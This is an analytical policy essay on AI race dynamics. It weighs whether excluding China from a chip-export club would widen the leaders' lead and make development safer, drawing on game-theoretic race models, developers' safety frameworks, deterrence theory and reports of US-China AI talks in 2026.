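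*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes a race in which a company that spends less on safety can work faster, so its rivals fall behind unless they cut their own precautions too. In the worst case it describes, they all cut so much that even the winner barely gains.

### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

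A team with capability 1.5 that takes every precaution scores 0.5. A team with capability 1 can therefore beat it by choosing a safety level below 0.5, which makes a disaster more likely than not.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's enmity, which ranges from 0 to 1. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

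The table shows the probability of disaster in a race, calculated with their formulas. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 2, and each team chooses the safety level that suits it best, given what the others do.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% | 60% |
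| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Less hostile teams take fewer risks because they lose less if a rival wins. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous.

Surprisingly, the risk increases when teams know more about capabilities. A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, can't tell whether cutting precautions would win it the race or only make its own victory more dangerous. If teams know only their own capability, weak teams cut precautions, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. If everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts precautions whenever the runner-up is close, which happens more often than all the teams being weak. The order of the last two rows can reverse when enmity is low and precautions slow teams down a lot.

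### Whether exclusion widens the lead

When every team's capability is public, only the gap between the two strongest teams matters. The runner-up can win if it sets its safety level below the leader's by more than that gap. The leader therefore keeps its own safety low enough that undercutting isn't worthwhile for the runner-up. The highest level that meets this condition is the gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

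Suppose an American developer has capability 1, a Chinese developer has 0.8, and enmity is 0.8. The American developer's safety level is the capability gap of 0.2 divided by the enmity of 0.8, or 0.25. The Chinese developer could overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.05, which would give it about a 5% chance of success. If it lets the American developer win, there is a 25% chance of a success worth 0.2 to the Chinese side, which also comes to 0.05, so it gains nothing by overtaking.

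Exclusion could change these numbers in several ways.

| Case | Capability of the runner-up | Enmity | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before exclusion | 0.8 (Chinese) | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Exclusion halves the Chinese developer's capability | 0.4 (Chinese) | 0.8 | 0.75 | 25% |
| The same, but a second American developer is close behind | 0.9 (American) | 0.8 | 0.125 | 87.5% |
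| The Chinese developer recovers and its government is more hostile | 0.8 (Chinese) | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

In the second row, exclusion reduces the risk, as its supporters hope. In the third, it has no effect, because the leader's nearest rival is another American company that can still buy chips. In the fourth, it makes the race slightly more dangerous. When the runner-up is Chinese, exclusion reduces the risk in this model only if it widens the gap proportionally more than it raises enmity. If enmity rises by a quarter, from 0.8 to 1, the gap has to grow from 0.2 to more than 0.25.

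The percentages mean little, since nobody can measure enmity or capability on these scales. But the third row is important because American companies also compete with one another, and a chip ban on China does not address that competition.

### Would members spend the lead on safety?

The main argument that exclusion slows a race is that a longer lead gives members more time before they have to release a model. If Chinese developers are six months behind, as Scher and colleagues estimated, an American company can delay a model by almost that long without losing its lead. If exclusion widened the gap to eighteen months, members could spend a year on testing and still be six months ahead.

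Exclusion might also reduce the number of states that can train frontier models, which would help if more competitors mean more risk. But certified members would find it easier to buy chips, so some might train models they would not otherwise have attempted. Whether the number of competitors fell would depend on how many chips the club sold to its members.

The extra time reduces risk only if members use it for precautions, and doing so shortens their lead. American officials have mostly talked about keeping the lead. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that American AI companies must maintain their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A government that sees the lead as a defence has little reason to let its companies give up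 some of it to take precautions.

Other American decisions suggest that the United States was not using its lead mainly for safety. The Trump administration called its AI strategy of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. In January 2026 it opened the way for H200 sales to China in return for a fee, trading part of the lead for money. President Trump was still resisting curbs on AI that September, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Later that month he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

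The developers' record is more mixed. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against weapons misuse before it had established that the model needed them. A month earlier, OpenAI had written into its *Preparedness Framework* that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI attached conditions, including that it would announce the change publicly, but the clause still allows it to respond to a competitor's weaker safeguards by weakening its own, as developers would in a race. A wider American lead over China would make a Chinese company less likely to trigger the clause, but an American rival could trigger it as easily as before.

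So members would probably need a rule requiring them to use their lead for safety work, such as a minimum testing period for every large model. The proposals for clubs with safety rules could include such a rule, but an export control alone doesn't contain one.

### Why exclusion might speed the race up

The opposing argument is that exclusion gives a state a strong reason to build its own chip industry, as China is doing, and that an excluded state has no duty to follow rules it never accepted. If members limited their training runs to 10^24 FLOP, a Chinese developer with enough chips could train a model with ten times that much compute without breaking any promise.

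A shortage of chips can also make precautions take up a larger share of a developer's computing capacity. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and needs 10,000 of them, a tenth of its capacity, for a month to test a new model. If exclusion leaves it with 40,000 chips, the same tests take a quarter of its capacity, and its managers will be more tempted to shorten them.

Fear of falling behind for good may matter more than either. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* analyses when a state that is behind in a race will use a technology before learning how to make it safe. A state that is only moderately hostile to the leader, or not very capable, waits unless it catches up, but one that is very hostile and fairly close behind takes the risk. A somewhat wider lead can therefore be more dangerous than a narrow one. Exclusion would be most harmful if it left China close enough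 to win by taking risks but too far behind to win without them.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found similar behaviour in a laboratory. Participants who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, and they also responded to their opponent's previous choices. The experiment is only weak evidence about governments, which have advisers and much more to lose than volunteers in a game.

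Members might still think that they have to race because China will race whatever they do. In game theory this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whether or not the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, dispute that description, arguing that supporters of racing overestimate its benefits and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. If they are right, one drawback of a chip ban is that it can make China more likely to race, especially when American officials describe the ban as a way to stay ahead.

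Using the lead to pause could also have a drawback. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) conjectures that a firm that stops first may encourage the others to race for longer, because having one fewer dangerous project makes the world safer for those who continue. The conjecture is about firms, but a club whose members paused while China stayed outside would be taking the same chance.

A lead also gives little protection against accidents elsewhere. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends its model to a race in which the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more. Each side bears the burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rival, so both take fewer. If AI can do serious damage before anyone has won, an accident in a Chinese data centre could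 harm American developers even if they had a large lead.

China's behaviour in 2026 only partly fits this argument. A government determined to build the most powerful AI first would hardly have limited its companies' H200 imports, and Bessent complained of a "paucity of orders" for the chips. Exclusion has clearly encouraged a rival chip industry, but there is less evidence that it has made Chinese developers reckless.

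### What members could no longer see

A club keeps records only of the chips it controls. On the earlier figures for 2026, Nvidia would have supplied about four-fifths of the compute China could have added as a member, so the club would have had records of that share even if China had registered none of its own chips. With China excluded, the club would have no records of chips made there, and smuggled chips would have disappeared from its records too.

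When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia to train a model, the data centre's owner knows roughly how many it is using and for how long. If club members ban such rentals, the company loses access to those chips, but any work it moves to China becomes harder for outsiders to follow.

Members could still usually find large data centres by satellite. A building's size and power supply show how much compute it might contain, but not what the operator is training or how carefully.

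The model by Armstrong and colleagues suggests that a race is safer when states know less about each other's capability, but Emery-Xu and colleagues show that this does not always hold. In their model, luck can let the weaker state win, and a number called decisiveness sets how much a higher score improves a state's chance of winning. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time if decisiveness is 1, 77% if it is 6, and almost always if it is 30. In the example they plot, knowing each other's capability makes the race safer below a decisiveness of about 6 and more dangerous above it. States compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut precautions drastically when they discover they are close.

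The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of not knowing a rival's strength. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's arsenal, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. By 1961, when American officials learned that the Soviet Union had four, the United States had built 40. Hidden information cannot fully explain the American buildup, because the United States kept building after it knew the truth and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

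Secrecy can also help to prevent a race, as Emery-Xu and colleagues think it did in South Africa, because rivals did not know how far ahead the country was. South Africa refused international inspections of its reactors, and the United States stopped exporting nuclear fuel to it. This exclusion did not stop it from assembling its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990. Other governments were calm only because they were misinformed.

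The further the club sets China back, the more both sides would gain from knowing it, because members could then slow down more safely. But excluding China also removes some of the records that would show how far behind it is. Members that cannot rule out a secret Chinese project will find it hard to justify a pause to their own voters.

Secrecy also makes a voluntary slowdown harder to sustain. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share the risk of a disaster and choose how fast to advance. The firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace if they can hide what they have achieved. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing is likely to promote secrecy, so the two can reinforce each other.

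Club members would also have some uncertainty about each other's latest capabilities. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that others see a firm's latest capabilities only after a delay, because companies use new models internally before releasing them. Inspectors could shorten that delay in members' data centres, but not in China's.

### Sabotage and preventive action

A state that fears defeat can also attack the leader's project instead of speeding up its own. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, bases a theory of deterrence on this threat. They argue that any major power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build an AI that could dominate it, perhaps by corrupting a training run through a cyberattack and, if that failed, by bombing the data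 centre. If every state expects its bid for dominance to fail, none should have a reason to try. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.

If the theory is right, a successful chip club would give China its strongest reason to attack. Exclusion is supposed to widen the members' lead, and the Chinese government might decide to act before that lead became permanent. It would also have less to lose. Blockading Taiwan or damaging its factories would harm Chinese companies if China bought millions of chips made there, but would mostly harm the members if China bought none.

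The theory has weaknesses that exclusion would make worse. A government needs to know when a rival is getting close, but AI improves gradually and no test marks the point at which an attack becomes justified. A government that acts too early may start a war over a harmless model, while one that waits too long may be unable to stop the project. Mistakes are more likely when each side has to guess what is happening in the other's data centres.

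Sabotage may also achieve little. An attacker can destroy a building, but the developer may have copies of its model elsewhere and continue with other chips. A project spread over many small sites would be especially hard to find and stop. An excluded state that feared an attack would have good reason to spread out its chips, which would reduce visibility further.

Defenders of exclusion can answer that a state with few chips is less likely to build anything worth attacking. That makes members less likely to strike China, but it doesn't reassure China about the members. Members could provide some reassurance without selling China any chips, for instance by giving notice of their largest training runs or letting Chinese experts observe some tests. China might then be less likely to assume the worst, though members would have to reveal information about projects they consider secret.

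### The talks between Washington and Beijing

An end to all cooperation on AI safety would be a strong argument against exclusion. The events of late 2026 suggest that talks can continue alongside a chip ban, but they don't show that the two governments would agree to anything demanding.

By 24 September the United States and China had held their first AI dialogue, according to Roytburg (2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*), although officials had also discussed AI risks in Geneva in 2024. On 26 September both governments confirmed that they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The White House also promised a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"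 dialogue amid AI tensions*).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department announced its remote access rule. The Chinese government went ahead with the meeting and kept AI on the agenda. Its summary said both sides had pledged greater cooperation on AI but gave no specific measures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The American government had not yet published its own account.

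Bessent gave more detail the next day, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. This is a specific claim by a senior official who had just returned from the meeting, but it is not a published text. The Chinese news agency Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), was broader. It said Xi had called for the two countries to work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Xi and President Biden had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so a wider pledge on military AI would be a real but modest step.

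Reports of "minimum guardrails" have less support. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) states that the leaders agreed to establish them. iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reports, in Czech, that Trump said he and Xi thought it would be positive to have at least minimal safety measures. Asked what these would be, he said they had not discussed definitions. The two men apparently share an opinion, but it doesn't oblige either government to act.

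The confirmed commitments are also the easiest kind to keep during a chip ban. A channel for incidents benefits both countries whoever is ahead, and it doesn't require either to limit a training run or open a data centre to inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union went further during the Cold War, setting up a hotline in 1963 and agreeing limits on nuclear missiles in 1972 while CoCom continued to deny the Soviet Union technology. Each side could check the missile limits largely by satellite, without inspectors on the other's territory. Limits on AI training would be much harder to check from outside, so they would need more of the trust that exclusion tends to damage.

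It is not clear whether the Super Intelligence Dialogue met on time. Neither AsiaOne nor The Straits Times mentions a session in its report on the Shenzhen summit. China has meanwhile begun to restrict more of its own technology. At the end of November it announced export controls on some robots and their software, to take effect on 29 December. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), citing Reuters, says that limits on selected AI products are to follow.

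Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit near Miami. TASR's *Trump nevie, či bude Putin na nadchádzajúcom summite G20 v Miami* (2026) gives the summit's dates as 14 and 15 December. A jointly published text on military AI, or a report from the dialogue's first session, would be better evidence of cooperation than another friendly meeting.
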